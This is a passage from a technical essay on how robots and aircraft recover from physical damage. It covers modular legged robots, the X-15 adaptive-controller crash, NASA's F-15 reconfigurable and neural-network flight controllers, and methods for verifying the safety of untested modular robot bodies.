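*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to robots that lose whole parts of their bodies. The paper is a preprint of work that *PNAS* published in March 2026. Each module consists of two rigid bars joined by a ball that contains a motor, a battery, sensors and a processor. It can roll, turn and jump by itself. Several modules together form a "metamachine", in which some act as legs and others as a spine or tail.

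Metamachines can compensate on their own for a lost leg, but Yu and colleagues write in the preprint that they "cannot yet" take in new modules or reconfigure themselves to repair damage. The word "reconfigurable" in the title means that a person can bolt together up to five modules in hundreds of billions of different arrangements.

The damage tests used a four-legged robot made of five modules, one of which served as a spine. The researchers trained four expert policies in simulation, one each for the intact robot, the robot without one leg, the robot without both hind legs, and a single remaining module. They recorded each expert's sensor readings and motor commands, then trained one new policy to predict the right command from recent readings. The new policy doesn't receive a list of which modules are still attached, so it has to respond to the difference between what its commands should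 do and what the sensors register.

On an intact body, the policy that can handle amputation reached 105.3% of the original policy's speed. Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the distance the two policies covered, so the result is better read as no measurable loss than as a 5% gain.

The researchers then cut the real robot three times, removing one hind leg at a random point along the module, then both hind legs, and finally everything except one module. After each cut, the new policy moved what was left of the robot further forward than the original policy did. This result is useful, but the original policy is a weak baseline because it was never trained with missing parts.

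Yu and colleagues call these damage scenarios "previously unseen", but only the exact places where they cut the robot were new. The policy had already trained on the general pattern of each loss: one leg missing, both hind legs missing, and a single surviving module. The locked joint in Zhong and colleagues' trials was a bigger departure from training. The outdoor walks that Yu and colleagues describe, over grass, gravel, sand and mud, used intact metamachines and shouldn't count as damage trials.

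The modules work independently and none is essential, which gives these robots an advantage over designs with one central body. The policy continued to send motor commands to severed modules and to receive their sensor readings. A crushed module would presumably send nothing, which would make the test harder, although the researchers did simulate dead modules that stayed attached. One drawback of the modules' independence is that a severed module in working order may keep moving on the ground. Its motor can exert 12 newton-metres, or about 50 newtons at the end of a 24 cm bar, which is enough to be a concern for anyone who picks it up.

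In the tests, the policy also ran on a separate computer that communicated with the modules by Wi-Fi, so the robot could lose any of its modules but still depended on that one computer and its radio link. Yu and colleagues say that their policies for walking, self-righting and jumping are small enough, in principle, to run on a module's own processor, but they do not say this about the amputation policy.

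### What recovered speed does not measure

Most of these studies judge recovery mainly by how far or fast the robot moves, or by how well it follows speed commands. These are sensible measures of whether the robot can continue a task, but they leave out much of what makes a damaged robot safe.

Stopping distance is one omission. It depends on speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

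A robot that walks at 0.7 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and can slow down at 2 metres per second squared would stop in about 19 cm. If a weak front leg halved its deceleration, it would need about 32 cm, nearly two-thirds more, even though it would score the same on a speed test. None of these studies reports a stopping distance, so the clearance that was safe for the intact robot may be too small for the recovered one.

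Speed scores can also hide falls. When the six-legged robot flipped over, its camera measurements could falsely show a jump of several metres forward or backward. Cully and colleagues therefore recorded any distance below zero or above two metres as zero. This stops the search from choosing such a gait, but it gives a robot that landed on its back the same score as one that stood still. Zhong and colleagues report falls separately, which is much more useful because a fall may break something else or hit someone.

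The load on the surviving joints is harder to observe. A 68 kg robot standing on four legs puts an average of 17 kg on each. On three legs, the average rises by a third to nearly 23 kg, and walking adds to that. Zhong and colleagues calculated that, with a weakened front-left calf, their posture module reduced that leg's share of the load from about 30% to 20%, so the other three legs together carried about 15% more. Gravina and colleagues found in simulation that letting the policy adjust its stepping rhythm reduced sudden accelerations in the healthy joints, compared with a policy that controlled only joint positions. That should reduce wear, but they did not test this by running the robot until a part wore out.

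Short trials make this problem worse. At 0.21 metres per second, a robot covers about a metre in a five-second test, and a gait that would overheat a motor after ten minutes could easily pass.

### Harm done while experimenting

Learning by trial and error can also damage the robot, because it has to try a poor movement before it can reject it. Cully and colleagues tested variants of their algorithm in simulation partly because running them on the real robot would have repeatedly worn it out or broken it. Their method needs far fewer trials than those variants, but the robot still performs each one with a body that may have a cracked joint or a loose cable.

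Preparation can remove some of the danger. For example, the arm's map contained no movements in which the simulated arm hit itself. But the simulated arm was undamaged, and a movement that is safe with eight working joints may cause a collision when one is stuck at 45 degrees. When the researchers tested a conventional learning method for comparison, they checked each movement beforehand in a simulation that included the damage, but a robot can't do this if it hasn't diagnosed the damage.

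Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, propose a more general answer. They keep the prepared map but add safety constraints to the search. In the usual form of this technique, the software makes two predictions for each movement: how much it would improve on the best result so far, and how likely it is to stay within a safety limit. It then multiplies them:

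value of a trial = expected improvement × probability that the trial is safe

If a lunging gait is predicted to add 0.10 metres per second but has only a 30% chance of being safe, its value is 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03. A cautious gait predicted to add 0.05 metres per second with a 90% chance of being safe has a value of 0.045, so the robot tries it first. Each trial updates the predictions of both speed and safety, and an unsafe result makes the robot avoid similar movements.

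The researchers tested this method on a simulated humanoid robot that had to crawl as fast as possible despite damage. The method made fewer unsafe attempts than the original, and the safe gaits it found were faster. It also did better than a version that treated speed and safety as separate goals. The result is good evidence against the claim that learning after damage must be reckless, though the test covered only one kind of robot, in simulation.

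Even a method that makes unsafe trials rarer may not prevent them all. If each trial independently has a 95% chance of being safe, a search of eight trials has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95^8) of including at least one unsafe trial. The designers must also choose a form of harm that the robot can measure. A limit on body tilt, for example, would not stop a cracked leg from breaking while the body is level. The safety estimate is likely to be least reliable on the first trial after the damage, because it then relies entirely on simulations of an intact robot.

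## Damage and recovery in machines in service

In a laboratory trial, researchers choose the damage and know when it will happen. Machines in service break at inconvenient moments, often while the operator is busy with something else. Records of those failures are less complete than trial results, but they include radio dropouts and operator errors, which trials mostly leave out. Flight tests fall in between, because the faults are usually staged but the machine carries a pilot and can crash.

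### How ground robots failed in the field

In the early 2000s, a group at the University of South Florida gathered failure records for robots used by rescue teams and the military. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) draws on ten studies of 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle. One study covered the rescue work at the World Trade Center, another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the rest were field tests.

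*Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) reports a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours for mobile robots. Carlson notes in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004) that the result depends on what counts as a failure. If failures occur at a constant average rate, a robot's chance of finishing an eight-hour shift without one is 67% with a mean of 20 hours and 26% with a mean of 6 hours.

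Repairs were slow too. The 13 robots averaged eight hours between failures but were available less than half the time, so the average outage must have lasted more than eight hours. Bjerknes and Winfield borrowed the figure of eight hours between failures for their swarm.

Carlson classified 44 failures from 13 studies. The most common physical sources were the control system and the effectors, the parts that move the robot or its tools. Many designs suited only a narrow set of conditions, and radio links often had too little range or capacity for work among buildings. Operators also caused failures, more often through slips (intending the right action but performing another) than through mistaken plans.

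The recovery methods tested in the laboratory address only some of the failures that occur in service. A stored set of gaits may help when a motor fails, but it can't restore a radio link, and it might worsen the problem if the control system is unstable.

In two of the studies, people could repair two-thirds of the failures in the field. In another study, however, 94% of the failures stopped the robot's task until someone finished the repair. A robot that could repair only its simplest faults might therefore avoid a lot of waiting, provided that jobs that are easy for a technician, such as refitting a track, are also easy for the robot.

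These figures describe robots more than twenty years old, so they give no basis for estimating how often a current legged or warehouse robot will break down.

### The X-15 and its adaptive controller

In the late 1950s, the US Air Force began testing aircraft controllers that adjust themselves. One of them, the MH-96, flew 65 times between 1961 and 1967 on the third X-15, a rocket-powered research plane.

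The X-15 climbed from dense air almost into vacuum and came back within minutes. A tail movement that turned it sharply at low altitude had almost no effect at the top of its climb. Its MH-96 controller compensated by changing its gain, which is how strongly a controller responds to an error. With a gain of 0.3, for example, an unwanted roll of 10 degrees a second moves the tail by 3 degrees.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the plane's controller set its gain. The controller compared the plane's rotation with that of an ideal model and raised the gain until the control surfaces began to tremble, a sign that the system was close to instability. It then adjusted the gain to keep the trembling small. This gave a strong response without measuring airspeed or air density.

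The MH-96 was designed to adapt to flight conditions, not damage, but it coped with some unusual changes to the aircraft. Technicians once fitted a distorted tail surface that had made another X-15 roll, and they also coated one side of the tail with about half an inch of experimental material. Neither change affected the plane's handling.

This tolerance also made changes in the plane harder for pilots to notice. They generally did not notice when electronic components failed in flight, because backup circuits and the adjustable gain made up for the loss. The controller also cancelled the slight change in balance that normally tells a pilot that the landing gear has come down. Pilots liked the convenience but were uneasy about losing familiar cues. The operator of a robot that compensates smoothly for damage could likewise fail to notice the damage.

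The method used the trembling to measure gain, and other signals could distort that measurement. Electrical noise could drive the gain down when the pilot needed more control. Large commands could saturate the circuit and hide the trembling, so that the gain rose past the safe limit. The tail surfaces, which could move no faster than 26 degrees a second, then fell behind their commands, and the oscillation sustained itself. Because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, trouble in pitch could leave no control for roll. NASA describes two flights on which the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

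#### The accident of November 1967

The same problem occurred on the aircraft's last flight, which killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. The times below are from Barshi, Statler and Orr's reconstruction in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | The motor of an experiment begins arcing and disturbs the electrical system |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
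| 2 min 21 s | Adams reports that he has lost the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams takes direct control of the small steering rockets |
| 3 min 18 s | Ground control tells him that he is in "real good shape" |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 begins to swing the control surfaces rapidly between their limits |
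| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams should have disengaged the MH-96 when he took direct control of the rockets. The evidence indicates that he forgot while under an extremely high workload. Barshi and colleagues conclude that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation, which produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. In the 1971 report's slightly different account, the adaptive controller also failed, but the loss of damping allowed the motions left over from the spin to continue until they exceeded the structure's strength.

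But it was the last of several failures. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment that caused the arcing, because they did not consider it critical to flight. Adams had no reliable backup for his instruments at high altitude, and he apparently misread a display that had two modes. Ground controllers received erratic data and heard his reports, but kept reassuring him. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted the mission when the warnings appeared.

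*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. A single accident can't give a meaningful accident rate, especially for a research plane flown at such extremes, but it is strong evidence against relying on an off switch alone. Adams could disengage the controller, but the aircraft broke up only 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and he was already dealing with an inverted dive.

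### Staged damage on the F-15

In May 1983, an Israeli F-15 fighter lost almost its entire right wing in a collision during training. Tomayko recounts in *The Story of Self-Repairing Flight Control Systems* that the pilot twice stopped the aircraft from spinning, landed at 250 knots, and only then discovered that the wing was gone. The manufacturer's engineers later calculated that he could have kept control only within about 20 knots either side of the correct speed, a range he had found by feel.

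The US Air Force and NASA wanted software to make such damage easier to handle. Their self-repairing flight control system flew 25 times on a NASA F-15 between December 1989 and April 1990. The system compensated for damage but did not repair it. One program detected a damaged control surface by comparing the aircraft's accelerations with a model's predictions. A second estimated how much effect that surface still had, and a third, called the mixer, spread the pilot's commands across the remaining surfaces.

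Software simulated the damage by locking the right half of the tail at an angle or making it behave as if 50%, 80% or all of it were missing. The detector caught only 61% of these faults overall, and 25% on one flight. The whole system's coverage therefore could not have exceeded 61%, however well its other programs worked. Tomayko writes that the detector was right whenever it reported a fault, but he also describes a false detection on the second flight. Engineers blamed that error mainly on wrong weight figures in the computer.

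Pilots judged the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for the best handling to 10 for loss of control. The undamaged aircraft averaged 2. With simulated damage, the averages ranged from 4 to 7 without the system and from 4 to 5 with it. The system seems to have improved the worst cases and done little for the mildest.

On these flights, the team allowed the system to operate only between 15,000 and 25,000 feet and between 0.5 and 0.9 times the speed of sound. In the simulator, pilots had lost control after a recovery because they could not see how much less the aircraft could now do. Engineers therefore added a rectangle to the pilot's head-up display to mark the new limits. This seems a useful precedent for robots, whose operators also need to know that a recovered machine has less spare capability.

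The system also disengaged automatically if the aircraft rolled faster than 200 degrees a second. Safety engineers had insisted on making that limit permanent. They assumed nobody would roll a damaged aircraft that fast, but the pilots did, and then complained that the limit was too low. Tomayko takes this as evidence of the pilots' confidence in the system. It is also a reason to prevent enthusiastic operators from changing such limits.

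Disengaging returned the aircraft to its ordinary controller, which was safe because the tail was intact. If the tail had been shot away, disengaging would have left the pilot with a controller designed for an undamaged aircraft. Tests with reversible damage can show that a recovery works, but the fallback that makes those tests safe may not be available in service.

#### Faults that disappear on the ground

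The programme's other half, software that diagnosed faults during flight, was more successful. The F-15 carried it because Air Force maintenance crews could not reproduce up to half of the faults that fighter pilots reported. A fault that appears in a turn at six times the force of gravity may disappear when the aircraft is parked. According to Urnes, Stewart and Eslinger (1990), the software was especially useful for intermittent faults that appear only under manoeuvring loads or high hydraulic flow.

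The diagnostic software gave the right messages in nearly all of its tests. The team later had to cancel a flight on 30 March 1990 because part of the control system would not engage, and the ground crew could not reproduce the fault. Loose connectors and overheating motors are likely to cause similar faults in robots, so a robot that recovers by itself should also record what it sensed when the fault occurred. Otherwise a technician may find nothing wrong and return it to service.

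### A controller that learned in flight

NASA's next F-15 programme used neural networks, which are programs whose many adjustable numbers, or weights, come from training on examples. In 15 flights in March and April 1999, a network trained beforehand helped to control the aircraft. When the aircraft did not behave as expected, the network compensated without first identifying a fault, which was the step that had caused the most trouble in 1990.

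The engineers found the neural network hard to verify. Tomayko says that a neural network may give different outputs for identical inputs. This is true of a network that continues to learn, because its response depends on its earlier inputs, but a network with fixed weights should give the same output each time. The 1999 network had fixed weights, and the version designed to learn during flight stayed on the ground.

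In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe a learning controller that flew in 2006. It started from a simplified model of the aircraft and used three neural networks to correct its commands in roll, pitch and yaw. The networks adjusted their weights to bring the aircraft's response closer to the desired one, without information about which part had failed. The engineers capped the size of the weights and set the networks to ignore small errors so that they would not adapt constantly.

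The networks ran on a single experimental computer with no backup, so the engineers placed a limiter between it and the control surfaces. The limiter let commands change quickly within a narrow band, which could drift slowly to let the aircraft settle into a new balance. If a command pushed against the edge of the band for too long, or crossed a fixed outer boundary, the system disengaged.

Starting the system was deliberately harder than stopping it. To engage it with a simulated fault, the crew made as many as 14 switch and button selections, and the control room had to clear and confirm each one. The pilot had three ways to disengage it.

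#### Two pilots, opposite results

The project aimed to improve the damaged aircraft's handling by one full level on the Cooper-Harper scale, where ratings of 1 to 3 are the best level and 4 to 6 are the next. The table gives the pilots' ratings for moving the gun sight onto a turning target while software held the left tail surface still. Pilot B rated pitch and sideways control separately.

| Position of the locked surface | Pilot | Without learning | With learning |
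|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | A | 5 | 3 |
| 2 degrees off | A | 4 | 3 |
| 4 degrees off | A | 5 | 4 |
| Normal position | B | 4 pitch, 6 sideways | 3 pitch, 6 sideways |
| 2 degrees off | B | 2 pitch, 5 sideways | 5 pitch, 6 sideways |

With the surface locked 2 degrees off, learning raised the aircraft one level for pilot A but lowered it one level in pitch for pilot B. Pilot B also found the aircraft more prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections add to the motion they are meant to stop. With the surface locked in its normal position, learning raised pilot B's rating for that tendency in pitch from 2 to 5, where 1 means none.

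Two pilots and a handful of flights are too few to show whether the controller helped overall. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the pilot was learning as well as the controller. A person who has just worked out how a damaged machine responds may have to start again if its controller changes the response. Pilot A noticed that formation flying became easier after about 30 seconds, when the networks' weights had changed substantially. Pilot B's rating for holding the gun sight on the target moved from 4 to 3 to 5 during a single task.

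Recovery also made healthy parts work harder, as it did in the legged robots. When the left tail surface locked 4 degrees off its normal position, the right one moved a further 3 degrees and each aileron, a hinged surface on the wing, moved more than 5.5 degrees to keep the aircraft balanced. Bomben and colleagues limited the flights to manoeuvres with predicted loads within 70% of the design limit. Measured loads mostly stayed below that level, but some on the ailerons reached 84% of the design limit.

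The team had hoped to calculate these loads on board and use them as an automatic safety check, but the flight computer lacked the memory. The engineers later decided that the calculation would not have been accurate enough anyway. They also avoided larger faults, because an unexpected disengagement would have jolted the aircraft too much as it returned to normal control.

### Failures nobody had staged

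In 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 lost the hydraulic power that moved its control surfaces after an engine broke apart. The crew, helped by a pilot travelling as a passenger, steered by changing the thrust of the remaining engines. The aircraft crashed on landing at Sioux City, Iowa, but nearly two-thirds of those on board survived.

That flight partly inspired NASA engineers to write software that would do the same thing more precisely. Tomayko reports that most senior control engineers at the F-15's manufacturer doubted that such a responsive fighter could land using only its engines for control. Test pilot Gordon Fullerton disliked giving the commands through the control stick and asked for two thumbwheels, one for pitch and one for roll, which eliminated the pilot-induced oscillations. The F-15 eventually landed this way, and in 1995 Fullerton did the same with an MD-11, an airliner with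 the same engine layout as the DC-10.

The pilot still chose the flight path, while the software worked out the thrust, which is slow and awkward to manage by hand. An operator and a damaged robot could divide the work in a similar way. The operator might choose a safe place to stop, and the robot would work out how to get there on three legs.

This research reached production aircraft with the F/A-18E/F fighter. Its controller can reassign the work of a failed control surface, and the aircraft has no mechanical backup. Tomayko describes how the surface that provides nearly all the aircraft's manoeuvrability failed while a test pilot was making a low, fast pass. The reconfigurable controller kept the aircraft flyable, and the pilot landed safely.

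If the account is right, an automatic controller recovered from an unplanned failure. Tomayko's only cited source for it is an interview with James Urnes of Boeing, who had led the manufacturer's work on the earlier F-15 systems, so it is a company's account of its own product. It also includes no information on how often the same controller has failed to help.

### Spare parts on space probes

In 1961, Algirdas Avizienis began work for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) on STAR, a self-testing and repairing computer for space missions that might last decades. STAR left spare components switched off until they were needed, because the team reasoned that a component does not start to wear out until it is switched on. It also cut the power to failed components.

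IBM's engineers argued instead for redundant circuits that run all the time and vote, as in the computer they built for the Saturn launch vehicle. JPL rejected this for its probes, possibly because of the power it would consume. A long mission also weakens the case for voting. Suppose a component has a 40% chance of lasting the whole mission if it runs continuously. The probability that at least two of three voting components survive is then 3 × 0.4² − 2 × 0.4³ = 0.35, lower than for one component alone. If one runs while the other two stay switched off until needed, and the spares neither age nor fail to start, the probability of having a working component throughout the mission is 0.93.

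STAR never flew. Tomayko suggests this may be because critics objected that each component depended on a single switch. If each changeover succeeds nine times in ten, the 0.93 falls to 0.87, which is still far better than voting. But JPL's deep-space probes adopted the practice of leaving spare equipment off and turning it on for critical phases.

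## Methods for checking a body that nobody has tested

A modular robot can have billions of possible bodies, most of which will never be built, whereas the engineers who staged damage on the F-15 had one aircraft and a short list of faults.

### Counting the bodies

Yu and colleagues estimated this number for their legged metamachines, although their damage trials used only one shape. Each module has 18 docks, and two docks can join in three orientations, so two modules can connect in 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 ways. In 144 of these the parts would collide, which leaves 828. Because the modules are identical, most of these connections form pairs that give the same body with the modules swapped. The other 42 use the same dock on both modules and have no counterpart. Counting each pair once leaves 435 different bodies.

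For larger bodies, the researchers made an estimate. A body of N modules has N − 1 connections, and each connection occupies two docks. That leaves 18N − 2(N − 1) = 16N + 2 docks free. A new module can attach to any of these with any of its own 18 docks, in three orientations, which gives about 16N × 54 = 864N choices. Any of the N + 1 modules could have been the last to join, so the same body turns up about N + 1 times. Each new module therefore multiplies the count by about 864N/(N + 1). Starting from a single module, most of the fractions cancel:

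number of bodies ≈ 864^(N−1) / N

The formula gives 432 for two modules, close to the exact 435, and about 110 billion for five. Testing each of the 110 billion for one minute, without a break, would take about 212,000 years.

Some of these bodies are impossible because their modules would collide. But in a random sample of designs with two to five modules, about 70% could hold their neutral pose without self-collision, so ruling out the impossible designs still leaves most of them to check. Yu and colleagues built four multi-module bodies.

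A robot that starts from one known shape and never rearranges itself is much easier to test. If it has five modules, and each can be working, weak, locked or missing, there are 4^5 = 1,024 combinations, which would take about 17 hours to test at one minute each. The number of combinations becomes enormous when the robot can also reconnect its remaining modules.

### What 300 successes show

A one-minute test shows only that a body can walk once. Suppose that a robot fails on a fraction p of its trials, and that one trial does not affect the next. The chance of n successes in a row is

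(1 − p)^n

If a robot fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A robot that fails once in a hundred trials on average would complete 300 without a failure less than 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 = 0.049. An engineer who sees 300 successes and no failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for n shows that, for small p, it takes roughly 3/p trials without a failure to establish with the same confidence that the failure rate is below p.

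| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all successful | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | half an hour |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3 weeks |

If one trial fails, the 1% row requires about 470 trials instead of 299. Published damage trials are far smaller. Cully and colleagues ran their six-legged robot 40 times in each condition, and even 40 perfect runs would show only that the failure rate was probably below about 7%.

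The calculation also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Three hundred walks on a laboratory floor with fresh batteries are weak evidence of how the robot will walk on gravel or with worn connectors. Repeating 300 trials for every five-module metamachine would take about 64 million years, so engineers need a way to apply evidence from tested bodies to untested ones. They can limit the robot to approved configurations, prove properties of its modules, have it check each new body before it moves, or monitor it as it runs.

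### A list of approved configurations

The simplest method is to limit the robot to shapes that engineers have already tested. Testing twenty shapes at five hours each takes 100 hours, which a small team could manage in a few weeks. The robot then needs a list of the tested shapes and a rule that it must stop if its body matches none of them.

Damage quickly adds bodies to the list. If each of the twenty shapes has five modules and any one of them may be dead, there are up to 100 more bodies to test. Allowing for any two dead modules adds another 200. Testing all 320 would take 1,600 hours, or 200 eight-hour days. The list must also include the shapes the robot passes through between approved configurations. For example, the snake robot's seven-move repair passed through six intermediate shapes.

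Calculation can rule out some robot bodies before anyone tests them. In *Effortless creation of safe robots from modules through self-programming and self-verification* (2019), Althoff, Giusti and colleagues did this to choose the best modular arm for a given task. Their software first discarded arms that could not reach the start and end points, then those whose motors were too weak to hold those positions. It ran the slower checks, for motor limits and collisions along the whole movement, only on the remaining arms. The aim was to save time and energy, but the same order of checks would suit a safety list.

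The approach fails when the robot suffers damage the engineers did not anticipate, such as a bent leg. It can also fail if the robot's record of its own shape is wrong. If modules separated but still registered as docked, as some did in the York trial, the robot could match the recorded shape to an approved entry and keep operating.

### Proofs about modules and joints

A proof can cover bodies that are on nobody's list if it starts from the modules and the rules for joining them. The metamachines provide enough data for an example. Yu and colleagues measured that a dock withstands a torque of 150 newton-metres. Each module weighs about 1.37 kg and is 62 cm long when straight. If n modules form a straight horizontal arm with one end fixed to a wall, the torque on the first dock is the arm's weight multiplied by half its length:

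torque = 13.4n × 0.31n ≈ 4.16n² newton-metres

Five modules give 104 newton-metres, and six give 150, which leaves no margin. An engineer could therefore forbid straight unsupported arms of more than five modules in any body, tested or not. This limit applies only to an arm at rest. If sudden movement doubles the load, the limit drops to four modules.

It is relatively easy to prove that a body is strong enough for a known load. *Lifelong Robot Recomposition via Persistent Categorical Modeling* (Swanbeck and Pryor, 2026) cites earlier work that checks modular designs for stability under gravity, self-collision and motor force limits. It is harder to prove that a body can walk without falling, because that also depends on friction, timing and the control policy. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics*, a research agenda by Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues (2025), notes that many tools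 can analyze software and physical motion together, but that no practical tool yet handles the scale and complexity of robots.

Proofs of this kind can use only what a module's description contains. In Swanbeck and Pryor's system, a colour camera and a thermal camera both supply a stream of images, and the software treats them as equivalent for finding people. Swanbeck and Pryor point out that the two cameras would not be interchangeable for finding objects close in temperature to their surroundings.

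Damage creates a similar gap between a part and its description. After a dock cracks, its entry still gives its original strength of 150 newton-metres, so a proof that uses this figure applies to the robot as it was before the damage.

### IMPROV, an arm that models itself

In the third approach, the robot checks its new body itself. Althoff and colleagues built a modular arm, IMPROV, that does part of this. They made it from heavily modified parts of a commercial arm and some rigid link modules of their own. People assemble it by hand, so it does not reconfigure itself, but once assembled it writes its own control program and checks its own movements.

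Each module stores:

- its shape, for collision checks
- the positions and angles of its connections and joint axes
- its mass, its centre of mass and its inertia, or resistance to rotation
- for joint modules, the friction in the joint

Most of these values came from design drawings and data sheets. The researchers measured friction and motor inertia by running each joint.

After assembly, the arm's central computer builds a model as follows:

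1. It reads the data from every module.
2. It works out where each joint axis lies in relation to the next one. The standard notation for robot arms allows several descriptions when two axes are parallel or cross each other, so the researchers added rules that leave only one.
3. It merges all the rigid parts between two joints into a single link. A 2 kg part centred 10 cm from the joint and a 1 kg part centred 40 cm from it make a 3 kg link centred at (2 × 10 + 1 × 40)/3 = 20 cm.
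4. It calculates the torque that each motor needs for a given movement, and generates a controller from this.
5. It places the modules' shapes in the model, along with any object in the gripper, so that it can check for collisions.

Althoff and colleagues tried this on three arrangements of modules. The model's predicted torques were close to the measured ones, and the arm followed its path about equally well in each arrangement. Without retuning, conventional controllers became much less accurate when the arrangement changed, and sometimes became unstable as the arm gained joints.

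The researchers argue that automatic programming greatly reduces the risk of software errors. It avoids new programming mistakes for each new arm, but an error in the program that generates the controllers would affect every arm.

#### Checking movements near people

IMPROV must also avoid hitting people, whose next movements it can't know. It therefore calculates every place that a person could reach within a short time, given their present position, the measurement error and a limit on human speed. It then repeats this cycle:

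1. It plans the next short stretch of its task, followed by a manoeuvre that brings it to a standstill.
2. It checks whether the arm, at any moment during either part, could meet the person in any place they could have reached by then.
3. If not, it carries out the stretch and starts the cycle again.
4. If so, or if the check does not finish in time, it carries out the stopping manoeuvre that it verified in the previous cycle.

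The arm begins at rest and starts each stretch of movement only if it has a verified way to stop at the end, so one is always available. If the computer that plans new movements fails, the arm stops by default. The person can still touch the arm, but only once it is stationary.

For example, suppose a person's hand moves at no more than 2 metres per second and the robot arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop. The hand could travel 60 cm in that time, so the robot arm has to stay at least 60 cm away, plus an allowance for measurement error and delay. A slower robot arm stops sooner and can work closer to the person. In the researchers' demonstration, the robot arm slowed down as someone approached and stood still while their hand was next to it.

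The check takes less than a seventh of a millisecond, not counting the time needed to locate the person, and the researchers found 500 updates a second practical. Six infrared cameras tracked markers on the person's body. A robot in a collapsed building would not have these cameras, and the people there would not be wearing markers.

The guarantee also depends on the speed limit assumed for human movement. For their user study, Althoff and colleagues used 2 metres per second, a value from an international safety standard. When they checked their models against recorded human movement, apparently including sport and acrobatics, they needed a limit of 14 metres per second to cover every part of the body. Most factory work involves slower movement, but a worker who stumbles could well move a hand faster than 2 metres per second.

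#### The user study

Thirty people aged 22 to 30 assembled a jigsaw puzzle next to the arm, fetching the pieces from inside its workspace. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the arm and did not tell them which. One version used self-verification, and the other stopped whenever a person entered a fixed safety zone. Each person did the task 12 times, in three sessions over up to eight days.

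The arm's median idle time was 36% lower with self-verification. The time people took to finish the puzzle did not differ significantly between the versions.

This is a substantial gain in productivity, though almost any method that lets an arm work with someone nearby would reduce idle time compared with a fixed zone. The study's 360 trials, divided between two versions, were too few to detect a rare collision, so the evidence that the arm is safe comes from the mathematical argument and its assumptions. The study also did not test what happens after a change of body, because the arm stayed in one configuration throughout. The researchers separately demonstrated the checks on arms with six and eight joints.

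The Technical University of Munich, where the group works, lists certification for use outside cages as an aim of the project. Althoff and colleagues suggest that an agency could certify the verification software once instead of certifying every arm. That argument is reasonable for collisions with people, but the software does not check whether a connector will hold or whether the gripper will drop its load.

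#### When the stored data are wrong

The modules' data describe them as they were when new, so an arm could go on passing its own checks despite damage or wear. If a fall bends an 80 cm link by five degrees, its tip will be 7 cm from where the model places it. A worn brake could be worse. If the stopping time in the earlier example rose from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, a hand could travel a metre before the arm stopped, but the arm would still allow for only 60 cm.

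The arm could repeat the researchers' comparison of predicted and measured torque after every assembly or hard knock. It would move each joint slowly, with nobody near, and not start work if the two torques differed too much. This should reveal a stiff joint or a missing part, but it might miss a crack that has not yet changed how the arm moves. A self-model like that of Bongard, Zykov and Lipson could correct a faulty description of the arm, but the robot would first have to move using that description.

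### Checking that the parts suit the task

A robot can move safely and still lack something its task requires. Swanbeck and Pryor address this with software that describes every component, whether hardware, program or behaviour, by what it requires and what it provides. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once, checks the current combination of components. If that combination fails, the solver looks for another that meets every condition.

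The demonstration used a four-legged robot that searched a building for people. In a dark room, its colour camera no longer produced usable images. The solver chose a thermal camera and matching software. A human teammate fitted the camera, following instructions in an augmented-reality headset, and the robot changed its own software. The solver took 4.9 to 6.7 seconds for problems of this size on the robot's own computer.

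When no combination works, the software reports the cause, calculates the smallest relaxation of the requirements that would help, and waits for an operator to approve it. In one test, the researchers set a budget of $500 for a robot whose laser scanner cost $20,000. Out of 94 conditions, the software identified the scanner's cost as the problem in 0.08 seconds. The other planners they tried reported no cause.

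The solver can also prefer the solution that changes the fewest components. When a cheaper camera became available, it kept the existing one, although a planner that considered only cost would have replaced the camera and its software. Swanbeck and Pryor include this preference because changes take time and effort. Making fewer changes also benefits safety, because more of the evidence from the robot's earlier tests still applies.

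The method can detect only problems for which somebody has written a condition. The robot detected the darkness because its camera software measured image brightness, but it could miss a cracked lens, which might leave the brightness normal. If no condition covers balance, the method can also miss that a heavy new sensor makes the robot unstable, even though the parts are compatible.

The solver is also slow. A robot walking at half a metre per second would cover about three metres while the solver worked, so something faster has to keep the robot safe in the meantime.

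### Monitors and trusted fallbacks

A monitor can check the robot as it runs and hand control to a simple fallback, such as stopping or sitting down, when the robot exceeds a limit. Engineers then have to show that the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them work on every body, but they don't have to prove this for the learned policy. The limiter on NASA's learning F-15 followed this principle, as does the stopping manoeuvre in IMPROV.

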